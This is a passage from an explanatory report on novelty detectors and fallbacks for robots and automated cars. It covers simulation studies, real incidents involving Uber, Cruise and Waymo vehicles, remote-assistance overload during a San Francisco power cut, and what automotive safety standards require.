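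They also worked out which of these falls a simple fallback, freezing the arm, could have prevented. For each dangerous episode, they went back from the fall one step at a time and replayed the rest with the arm frozen, until they found a step early enough to prevent the fall. Nobody could do this with a real arm, because it never meets exactly the same conditions twice.

| Change | Tasks completed | Dangerous falls | Falls that freezing could prevent |
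|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box sliding at 0.25 metres per second | 44 | 68 | 27 |

In the 100 episodes with the heavy box, the arm completed its task in 82 and had a dangerous fall in 30, so at least 12 episodes had both. Counting only failed tasks would have missed those falls. All 500 episodes across the five changes were novel, but 302 had no dangerous fall.

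The researchers tested three detectors. A nearest-neighbour detector compared the current positions and speeds with those from training. An LSTM network predicted the next few states from the preceding ones, and PEDM, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier, predicted how each action would change the scene. Both used their prediction error as the novelty score. The three detectors had average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90 on the usual benchmark task of judging whether a given moment comes from a changed environment.

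Haider and colleagues then set each threshold so that 99% of ordinary moments set off no alarm. They counted an alarm as a success only if it came early enough for freezing to work, and as false if it came in a changed episode that would have ended without a dangerous fall. The detectors caught an average of 52%, 55% and 65% of the dangerous falls, and their false-alarm rates were 85%, 84% and 81%.

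These figures look worse than random guessing, partly because of how the researchers counted. They scored a late alarm before a fall as a miss, but treated an alarm at any time in a harmless episode as false. The misses also seem to include falls that freezing could not have prevented. The published rates match whole numbers of episodes, so the counts can be worked out. PEDM, the best of the three, appears to have raised a timely alarm for 122 of the 151 preventable falls (81%) and an alarm in 227 of the 302 harmless episodes (75%). Even on this more generous count, an alarm was very little help in predicting whether the arm would drop anything.

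PEDM raised an alarm in nearly every episode with the large box, which is correct as novelty detection. But the arm dropped the box in only about half the episodes, and PEDM's alarms did not distinguish these from the rest. Haider and colleagues conclude that novelty detection is too sensitive and not specific enough to tell harmless situations from unsafe ones.

Such alarms disrupt useful work more in some cases than in others. Freezing the arm whenever it meets the large box loses little, because it completed only 14 of those tasks. The arm usually coped with the heavy box, however, and PEDM raised alarms in 39 of the 70 episodes without a dangerous fall while catching only 13 of the 30 falls. The detectors received only the positions and movements of the box and the gripper, which the extra weight does not affect until the gripper moves the box. By then, there is little time left for a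 warning.

The test may also understate how often the arm would stop in ordinary work. A threshold that passes 99% of ordinary steps still flags the other 1%. If an episode lasted 50 steps and the alarms were independent, about 40% of ordinary episodes would contain at least one. Real alarms cluster, so the share would be lower, but a warehouse arm that repeats the task thousands of times a day could still stop often.

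### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

Driving simulators allow a similar test at higher speed. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) tested three networks that had learned to steer by imitating a person. Each network drove three tracks at up to 30 miles an hour in the Udacity simulator, which is built on a game engine. It drove two laps of each track in ordinary conditions and in each of seven altered ones, which combined rain, snow, fog and a cycle of day and night, for a total of 72 two-lap runs across the three networks.

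The detector SelfOracle averages the reconstruction error of the camera image over several frames, so that a single odd frame doesn't raise an alarm. Its developers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from ordinary driving and used it to set the threshold that should give a chosen false-alarm rate. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if it fell in a window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

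| Intended false-alarm rate | Crashes and road departures predicted | False-alarm rate, altered conditions | False-alarm rate, ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its results don't include that combination. The detector predicts either 77% of the failures at the higher false-alarm rate or 56% at the lower one.

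An hour contains about 1,200 three-second windows. In ordinary conditions, a car would therefore raise roughly 55 false alarms an hour at a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, and two or three at 0.2%. Two or three an hour might be tolerable for a warning light, though hardly for automatic braking, and the miss rate at that threshold is 44%. In the altered conditions, the looser threshold gave 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones.

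Stocco and Calzana found that SelfOracle still had some predictive power six seconds before a failure, but they warn against overstating this result. The rain and darkness in their tests increased gradually, so the image was already unusual long before the car left the road. There would be no such early warning for an obstacle that appeared suddenly, such as a child's sledge sliding out from between two parked cars.

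### Asking the driving network instead

A reconstruction detector uses the camera image but not the driving network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared such a detector with an ensemble of driving networks trained from different random starting points. The ensemble raises an alarm when its networks' steering angles differ too much.

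They used recordings from the same simulator, which contained 265 failures. Some failures happened in severe weather or darkness, and some in milder weather. In others, the car left the road in sunshine because the researchers had deliberately damaged the driving network. The comparison also included ThirdEye, which examines the parts of the image that most influenced the steering. The last column of the table shows the share of alarms that were correct.

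| Monitor | Failures caught 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Correct alarms, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |

This is one of the best results for any monitor on a driving task, and the method takes little computing time. On an ordinary desktop processor, five small networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and fifty took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. The ensemble's advantage was largest with the spoiled networks, where SelfOracle caught 57% of failures on average and the ensemble of 50 caught 93%. The sunny images were familiar, so a detector that only compares images with the training data had little to detect.

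The figures are probably optimistic. Grewal and colleagues report each monitor's results at the threshold that worked best on these same failures, but an engineer would have to choose the threshold beforehand. The recordings also included only one ordinary sunny run for each of the three groups of failures, far too little to measure how often false alarms would interrupt normal driving. The networks are also small and only steer, so running fifty copies of a commercial self-driving car's software would take far more computing power.

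In milder weather, the ensemble of 50 caught every failure one or two seconds ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead, while SelfOracle caught 62%. The drop matters because a car needs early warning to stop in time. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second), a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.2 seconds to stop. With one second's warning, it would still be moving at about 4 metres per second when it reached the edge of the road. Slowing down might be enough to keep it on the track, but we can't tell from the study, because none of its alarms triggered the brakes.

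The same is true of the SelfOracle experiments. Both teams scored their monitors on recordings, and Stocco and Calzana left automatic recovery for later work. These studies are better evidence than tests on photographs, because the vehicle actually leaves the simulated road and the warning times are known. But they don't provide either of the probabilities *r* and *c*, which depend on the fallback.

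The monitor in Sharifi's *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2024) moves further from novelty detection by forecasting the safety measure directly, such as how far a taxiing aircraft will stray from the centre line in the next few seconds. In simulators for taxiing and driving, one of the forecasting networks predicted imminent violations well with an acceptable amount of computation. Such a monitor can ignore harmless oddities by design. But it is also a learned network, so its forecasts may fail on a runway surface or in a gust of wind unlike anything in its training.

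### The time budget

How much warning is enough depends on speed, braking and delay. If a car travels at speed *v*, brakes at a constant rate *a*, and starts braking only after a delay *t*, it stops after a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the second term is 400/12, or about 33 metres. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 2 metres. The table shows the results for an unfamiliar object that first comes into view 50 metres ahead.

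| Delay before braking | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 35 m | stops 15 m short |
| 0.5 s | 43 m | stops 7 m short |
| 1 s | 53 m | hits the object at 6 m/s |
| 2 s | 73 m | hits the object at 17 m/s |

The car has 0.83 seconds for everything that must happen before the brakes take effect. A camera that takes ten frames a second can take up to a tenth of a second to capture the object. Waiting for three alarms in a row, to filter out false ones, adds another fifth of a second, in which the car travels 4 metres. Computing the score takes little time by comparison if the networks are small. The car would travel 5 centimetres while the ensemble of five ran, and about 35 centimetres with the ensemble of fifty. If a large model took two seconds to answer, the car would travel 40 metres in that time and reach the object almost without slowing.

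Benchmarks rank detectors by how well they separate novel images from familiar ones, regardless of how long the computation takes. The ranking can change on the road, where a mediocre detector that responds in 20 milliseconds may prevent a crash that a much better one, taking two seconds, would be too slow to prevent.

### Recovery while a slow model works

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes AESOP, a system that combines a fast anomaly detector with a slow language model on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The fast detector runs all the time. When it raises an alarm, the language model assesses whether the anomaly endangers the drone, and the drone either continues its flight or goes to a recovery region to land.

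The drone keeps moving while the language model runs. An earlier planner, also tested in the experiments, does not account for this delay. It had ways to recover when the alarm went off, but the available options had changed by the time the language model finished, and the drone did not recover safely. AESOP plans for the delay, so a recovery region is still within reach when the answer arrives.

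The trials covered three kinds of flight. When there was no anomaly, the fast detector raised no alarm and the drone flew normally. When the anomaly was harmless, the drone slowed and descended while the language model ran, then continued to its goal. When the anomaly was dangerous, the drone landed in the region chosen for it. In further runs, the anomaly appeared at a random moment between one and four seconds into the flight, and AESOP landed the drone successfully each time.

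AESOP addresses the weakness that the robot-arm experiments exposed. Its fast detector can be oversensitive because a false alarm slows the flight for a few seconds rather than ending the mission. A model with broad general knowledge then distinguishes harmless novelty from dangerous novelty, and it is more likely to do so correctly than a measure of distance in feature space.

The perfect landings are good evidence that AESOP's planning works, but much weaker evidence about its detection. According to the paper, AESOP lands the drone each time "by design", meaning that the planner permits only flight paths from which the drone can still land. If the fast detector misses a hazard, the system doesn't query the language model, and if the language model classifies a dangerous anomaly as harmless, the drone flies on towards it. The landing guarantee also depends on the recovery region staying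 safe, which is easier to arrange over a test area than over a city.

Cars could use the same principle. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes gently after an alarm, at 2 metres per second squared, for the two seconds a slow model needs to check it. The car covers 36 metres in that time and slows to 16 metres per second. If the model confirms the danger, full braking takes another 21 metres, so the car stops after 57 metres instead of the 73 it would need without the early braking. It would still hit an object 50 metres away, but at about 9 metres per second instead of 17. If the alarm was false, the car has lost a little speed.

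### When stopping is dangerous

Gentle braking is also safer for the traffic behind. Suppose a second car is following 20 metres back, also at 20 metres per second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the automated car brakes fully and the driver behind then brakes just as hard, the two collide after about three seconds, with the rear car going 9 metres per second faster. The driver would have needed a gap of 30 metres to avoid the collision. If the automated car brakes gently for two seconds and then releases the brakes, the gap shrinks by only about 3 metres. In this traffic, false alarms cause crashes if the detector triggers full braking at every alarm, and the probability *c* is no longer small.

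Stopping can fail in other ways. An aeroplane on its final approach cannot stop. In the robot-arm experiments, freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of the sliding box's 68 falls, presumably because the box kept sliding whatever the arm did.

Slow vehicles in enclosed places are the favourable case. Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, describe an automated valet-parking system that the car-parts maker Denso tested in simulation. The car drives itself to a parking space at no more than 2.8 metres per second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. By the formula above, it stops within 56 centimetres once the brakes act, and a one-second delay adds only 2.8 metres. The designers treat a stationary car as safe, and their safety goal excludes collisions in which a pedestrian walks into one.

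Esen and Liao's monitor compares the object detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion, and converts any disagreement into a level of risk. When they put an animal or another object the detector had not been trained on in the car's path, the detector usually failed to recognise it. The monitor raised the risk level and signalled another component to stop the car. Most studies leave out this complete chain from novelty to fallback, which seems quite achievable at parking speed. But Esen and Liao report on their own company's system and give no count of trials, misses or needless stops. Their monitor also checks consistency rather than detecting novelty in the narrow sense, so its success provides little evidence about novelty scores.

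### Who chooses the novelty

In all these experiments, the people who built or selected the monitor also decided what it would be tested on. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that a disturbance is no longer truly unknown once researchers have defined it. They argue that their five changes can still serve as examples, because the arm and the detectors had never trained on them. That is fair, but a researcher who knows that the box will get heavier can hardly avoid thinking about weight when choosing a detector.

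The US defence research agency DARPA tried to deal with this in SAIL-ON, a programme that tested agents on novelties hidden from their developers. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame lists the lessons in his slides *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, which call for a "firewall" between those who generate the novelties and those who build the detectors. Leaks are a problem in all AI testing, but he considers novelty detection especially sensitive to them because the possible novelties are unlimited and even a hint about which kind to expect greatly narrows the search. If developers learn only that the changes will involve the weather, they can build a good weather detector and leave the rest of the problem unsolved.

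He recommends giving developers some novelties for debugging, as long as none of them appears in the test. The organisers should describe in detail everything that counts as known, because otherwise nobody can tell which alarms were false. The range of possible novelties should also be too large for developers to hand-write rules for most of them.

Scheirer also reports that detecting and characterising novelty were both very hard, and that detection is of little use by itself. An agent must distinguish "nuisance novelty", which it can ignore, from novelty that it must respond to. He suggests doing this by estimating regret, roughly how much worse things will go if the agent carries on as before, but adds that someone still has to choose a threshold. He considers AUROC, accuracy and several other standard measures inadequate because they measure only how well a system classifies. These are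 one participant's conclusions, presented in slides without supporting scores or trial numbers, but they agree closely with the robot-arm results, which came from a different team and a different task.

A firewall keeps developers from knowing the novelties in advance, but it doesn't remove the limits of the simulator. Someone has to program every object in it. To put a Onewheel on a simulated street, a designer must know that Onewheels exist, how they look, and how fast they accelerate and turn. The snow in the SelfOracle tests consisted of 100 to 800 particles a second, and the driving networks received images of 66 by 200 pixels. A detector that notices this snow may have learned about snow or only about the particle effect. The robot-arm detectors had no camera and received exact positions from the simulator, so they didn't have to handle the errors of a real vision system.

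Tests on physical robots remove that doubt, but a crash can destroy the robot, so researchers run few trials and tend to choose mild novelties. Sinha and colleagues found that field experiments were often limited to simple changes, such as replacing cups with bowls, switching from day to night, or showing roundabouts to a planner made for motorways. Others were one-off demonstrations, such as driving a rover through unfamiliar hallways. Sinha and colleagues ask for shared test suites with hidden scenarios that resemble the real failures of mature robots.

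Such failures are hard to stage because a mature robot can already handle the simple problems. A drone that has delivered parcels for a year has flown at night, in rain and over most kinds of roof. It may crash because of a combination that no designer would think to test, such as a new type of crane, low sun and a gust of wind.

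## What accidents and operating records show

Accidents reveal combinations of objects and circumstances that no designer thought to test. Public documents describe several accidents involving automated cars in enough detail to ask whether the car met an unfamiliar object or a familiar one in an unfamiliar arrangement, whether the software registered any uncertainty, and what the car did next. The answers give some idea of whether a novelty score computed from the camera image would have helped.

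### A pedestrian with no settled label

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had labelled her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
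| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the investigators' report, as quoted by Fortune (2019). A person with a bicycle is a familiar sight, but the designers had not provided for one in that place.

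The label "other" is already a crude novelty alarm. It came 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about that distance. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software was designed to use, would have stopped it in 28 metres. A better novelty score could hardly have come much earlier, and it would have made no difference unless Uber had connected it to the brakes.

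When Uber's software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gradually. In Tempe, the software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was already too late to prevent it by braking.

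Uber had in effect accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on a human operator to catch what the system missed. It had also disabled the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator was looking down at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Slowing gently for every object labeled "other" might have saved the pedestrian, but Uber could have tolerated this only if few harmless objects got that label in an hour of driving.

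### Familiar objects in odd arrangements

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup, and a second Waymo car hit it several minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move.

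Waymo does not say whether the software registered any uncertainty. A novelty score based on logits would probably have stayed low, because a pickup has the same features whichever way it faces. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, the odd angle would have raised the score only by hiding some of those features. The pickup's motion was much stranger than its appearance. A detector that compares predicted positions with actual ones, as two of the robot-arm detectors did, would have had a better chance of raising an alarm before contact.

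The second collision suggests how a fleet differs from a collection of human drivers. Its cars may all run the same software, so when one car misses a hazard, the next is likely to miss it too. Waymo's freeway failures in 2026 followed the same pattern. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, five on one day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

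Waymo attributes the May events to its software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A novelty detector might have helped with the first cause, but it would have had to react to the arrangement of the cones and signs, because the objects themselves are common. It would not have helped with the second, because the software had recognised the zone but gave it too little priority.

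Misses can therefore cluster across a fleet as they do across video frames. If every car misses the same 5% of hazards, and a badly marked closure on a busy freeway is one of them, car after car will miss it until somebody intervenes, though the operator has a chance to act after the first miss. Waymo began updating its software nine days after the pickup collisions, which is quick for engineering work, but preventing the second collision would have required a warning within minutes of the first.

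### Detection followed by the wrong response

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove into it, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles because the vehicles might slow without stopping in such conditions.

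A novelty score would have added little, because the software had already detected the hazard. Slowing down and moving closer, as the National Academies committee suggests for unidentified objects, can bring a car into floodwater. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This lowers *h*, the rate at which the cars meet the hazard, but does not change the detector or the fallback.

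The school-bus failures began with a more ordinary software error. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its signals on. Waymo's cars were programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, a car that had slowed or stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove past to clear the way, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo knows of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. Everything in these scenes could have been familiar, so a novelty detector would not necessarily have raised an alarm.

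Waymo installed a fix in November, but Austin's school district kept reporting cars that passed its buses. The district counted 19 incidents, five of them after a letter from Waymo about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later case, on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

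Until the remote worker answered, events went much as advocates of runtime monitors want. The software flagged uncertainty, the car stopped, and a person received a clear question. Better detection would not have changed the outcome, because the worker's answer was wrong. The worker was part of the fallback, so *r*, the probability that the fallback works after a correct alarm, depends partly on how likely the worker is to answer correctly.

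In the worst of these cases after the Uber death, the fallback injured someone. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

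Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports Exponent's finding that the software had failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. These errors led the car to keep moving when it should have made an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the sensors had detected the first collision and that the car slowed slightly just before it hit her.

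The only unfamiliar thing about the woman was her position after the impact. A left-hand camera on the car recorded the dragging, according to an investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. A novelty detector on that camera might well have given the image a high score, but an alarm would have helped only if it had made the car stay where it was. If the fallback for an unexplained event had been to pull over, a correct alarm would have triggered the same movement that injured her.

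### When hundreds of cars stop at once

Staying put causes different problems, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

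The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In its filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and a single car could stop several times.

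Waymo adds that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. The remaining 4% could still do serious harm. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. A bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling more than two and a half hours. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

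A dark traffic light is a familiar object in an unusual but well-understood state. Waymo had programmed a rule for it but had not prepared for so many dark lights. Each request was reasonable on its own, but hundreds of cars were sending them to the same group of people. An image-level novelty score would probably have made matters worse, because unlit streets look unusual and the score would have given the cars more reasons to stop.

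A small change in demand can overwhelm a group like this. Suppose there are 20 remote workers and each takes a minute to handle a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. At ten requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented, since Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

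The condition given earlier for a detector to reduce crashes, *h*(1 − *m*)*r* > *fc*, treats every false alarm as a separate event with the same chance *c* of causing harm. That is reasonable for one cautious car, which other drivers can go round. A power cut that sets off alarms across a city raises *f*, and it also raises *c* because each stopped car is harder to get past when the next junction is blocked too. A count of crashes also leaves out harm to people who were never near the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

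Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A novelty detector that relies on remote staff depends on those operations, so its safety case would have to cover staffing and hotlines as well as software.

Waymo has since set up internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. According to a company director in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), it can also mark a region as being without power, and cars there no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights. This is a sensible use of information that no single car has, but it removes a human check when road conditions are least normal. We would need to know how often remote staff had told a car to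 wait to judge whether the change is worthwhile. The 7,000 successful crossings are not enough to judge this, because some may have been safe only because a person confirmed them.

### What operators disclose

Car makers use "minimal-risk condition" to mean the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue, such as parked at the roadside. People disagree about whether a car that pauses in a junction while it waits for an answer has reached one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he wants the industry's definition to include a minimum level of safety, and he thinks the power cut shows why.

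Operators describe remote assistance in general terms, but numbers are harder to obtain. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) notes that robotaxi companies around the world use it to varying degrees, and that Waymo's staff respond to queries from the cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo said its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" and claimed confidentiality for its data on stops. Three weeks later it released the totals but still claimed confidentiality for the more detailed data in its quarterly reports. The city therefore still cannot see where the cars stopped or for how long.

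Waymo reasonably objects to treating every stop as a failure. It told the regulator that only an expert's review of each event can show whether the car really needed help. The city answered that its own staff should take part in these reviews, which would also help the city plan for earthquakes.

The public documents contain almost nothing about novelty detection. None of Waymo's four recall reports mentions a novelty score, a threshold or an alarm. They use words such as "detect", "recognize" and "predict", and in all four the form's field for the cause is empty or marked as not reported, although the school-bus report explains the cause elsewhere. A reader cannot tell whether a novelty detector was running on the flooded road or in the construction zones. If one was, it may have given a low score or raised an alarm that other software overruled. Each of these possibilities would need a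 quite different repair.

Cruise's conduct after the 2023 crash shows the risk of relying on an operator's first account. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but the company's representatives did not mention this to regulators at the first meetings. They played or tried to play a video that showed it, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The press saw only a version that ended before the Cruise car hit her. The law firm that investigated for Cruise found poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, but no evidence so far that employees had meant to mislead regulators.

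Even the eventual account of the crash is incomplete. Koopman (2024) based his analysis mainly on the investigation that Cruise had commissioned, and Cruise had redacted the technical part to protect business information.

### Crash rates and the detector's share

Waymo can fairly argue that a handful of failures means little against its overall record of more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the company claims 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers have, 91% fewer that cause serious injuries, and 92% fewer that involve pedestrians. These are Waymo's own figures, but even if they are somewhat exaggerated, the reductions would be a great benefit.

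We can still learn almost nothing about novelty detectors from accident and operating records. Suppose automated cars have 100 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 500, a reduction of 80%. If a novelty detector prevented five other crashes, the cars would have had 105 without it, a reduction of 79%. Nobody could identify that one-point difference in a fleet's record, because changes in the weather, the routes and the software all have larger effects. The cars' safety could come entirely from laser scanners, careful speeds and the absence of drunk driving.

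The record of failures has the opposite bias. Researchers learn about these cases because somebody was hurt, a school district complained or city traffic came to a standstill. When a detector flags a ladder on the freeway and the car changes lanes, there is no accident report. Companies hold more information than they publish. Waymo's own monitoring, for example, found the first known school-bus event, which led to no citation. The cases show that certain kinds of failure happen, but not how often they happen or how many similar failures detectors have prevented. They also all come from cars on American roads, most of them Waymo's, so they are a poor guide to drones, ships or warehouse robots.

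Replaying the recordings of these accidents through a novelty detector cannot by itself show that the detector could have prevented them. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame and ten independent frames a second, a detector would raise at least one alarm by chance in the five seconds before 92% of crashes. An alarm before a crash is evidence only if the same detector, at the same threshold, stayed quiet through the thousands of uneventful hours that the same fleet recorded, and operators have not released the recordings of those hours.

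## What safety standards and safety cases require

Outsiders cannot tell from accident records how much a novelty detector contributes to safety. The engineers who build a system need an estimate before releasing it, because in a safety case they can credit the detector only with the share of the risk that evidence shows it removes.

### How engineers assign a detector its share

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, engineers start by listing hazards. They rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. These three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most risk reduction (Henriksson, 2023, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*).

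Suppose the hazard is that a car drives into a road user it cannot identify, such as the Onewheel rider. In an invented example, the company would tolerate one such crash in 10 million hours, and the car without special measures would have one in 100,000 hours. The measures must therefore cut the risk by a factor of 100. The engineers expect a factor of ten from keeping a wider gap around everything that moves, and they assign the other factor of ten to the detector and its fallback. With *m* as the detector's miss rate and *r* as the probability that the fallback prevents the crash after a correct alarm, this requires

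(1 − *m*)*r* ≥ 0.9.

If the fallback works 95% of the time, the detector has to catch at least 94.7% of the hazardous novelty. The two factors of ten multiply only if the detector does equally well on the cases that the wider gap fails to prevent, and those may be harder to detect. Needless braking is also a hazard, so the engineers need a limit on false alarms, and they can derive it in the same way.

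They then have to turn the requirement into something the monitor can check. Ferreira and colleagues give the easy example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle in the laser signal, both in metres. A novelty score has no such physical meaning, so only testing can link a threshold on it to a number of crashes.

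ISO 26262 gives engineers limited help with that testing. Its software part lists 75 techniques for reducing risk, and Henriksson reports that at level D about two in three do not apply to machine learning or would need adapting. In fault injection, for example, testers corrupt a value in a program and check that the program handles the error. A neural network has millions of weights, so corrupting one reveals very little, and nobody can test all the combinations.

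### What the current texts ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448, often called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when every part is working as designed. A car that labels a Onewheel rider "pedestrian" is an example. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design where the risk is too high, and test the result. They then search for hazardous scenarios they had not thought of and estimate how likely the system is to encounter more of them.

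In ISO 21448, "unknown" means unknown to the engineers, which is different from novel to the network. The rare European traffic sign in Hodge and colleagues' example is known to the engineers but novel to a network trained on only a few images of it. The engineers may never have thought of a pickup towed backwards at an angle, even though a network has been trained on thousands of pickups. A novelty detector therefore covers only part of what the standard calls unknown.

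ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Its life cycle includes monitoring the AI's behaviour in operation, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers derive the AI system's safety requirements from several sources, including the definition of its input space and any weaknesses found in use. The older standards still apply alongside it. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, the first step is to decide which parts remain under ISO 26262 and which need the new guidance.

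The table also lists UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL; guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency; and AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for learned components. It includes two more texts, whose approval has taken longer.

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Lower the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios |
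| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Safety requirements for the AI system, and monitoring in operation |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case for the whole product, with indicators that show in operation whether its claims still hold |
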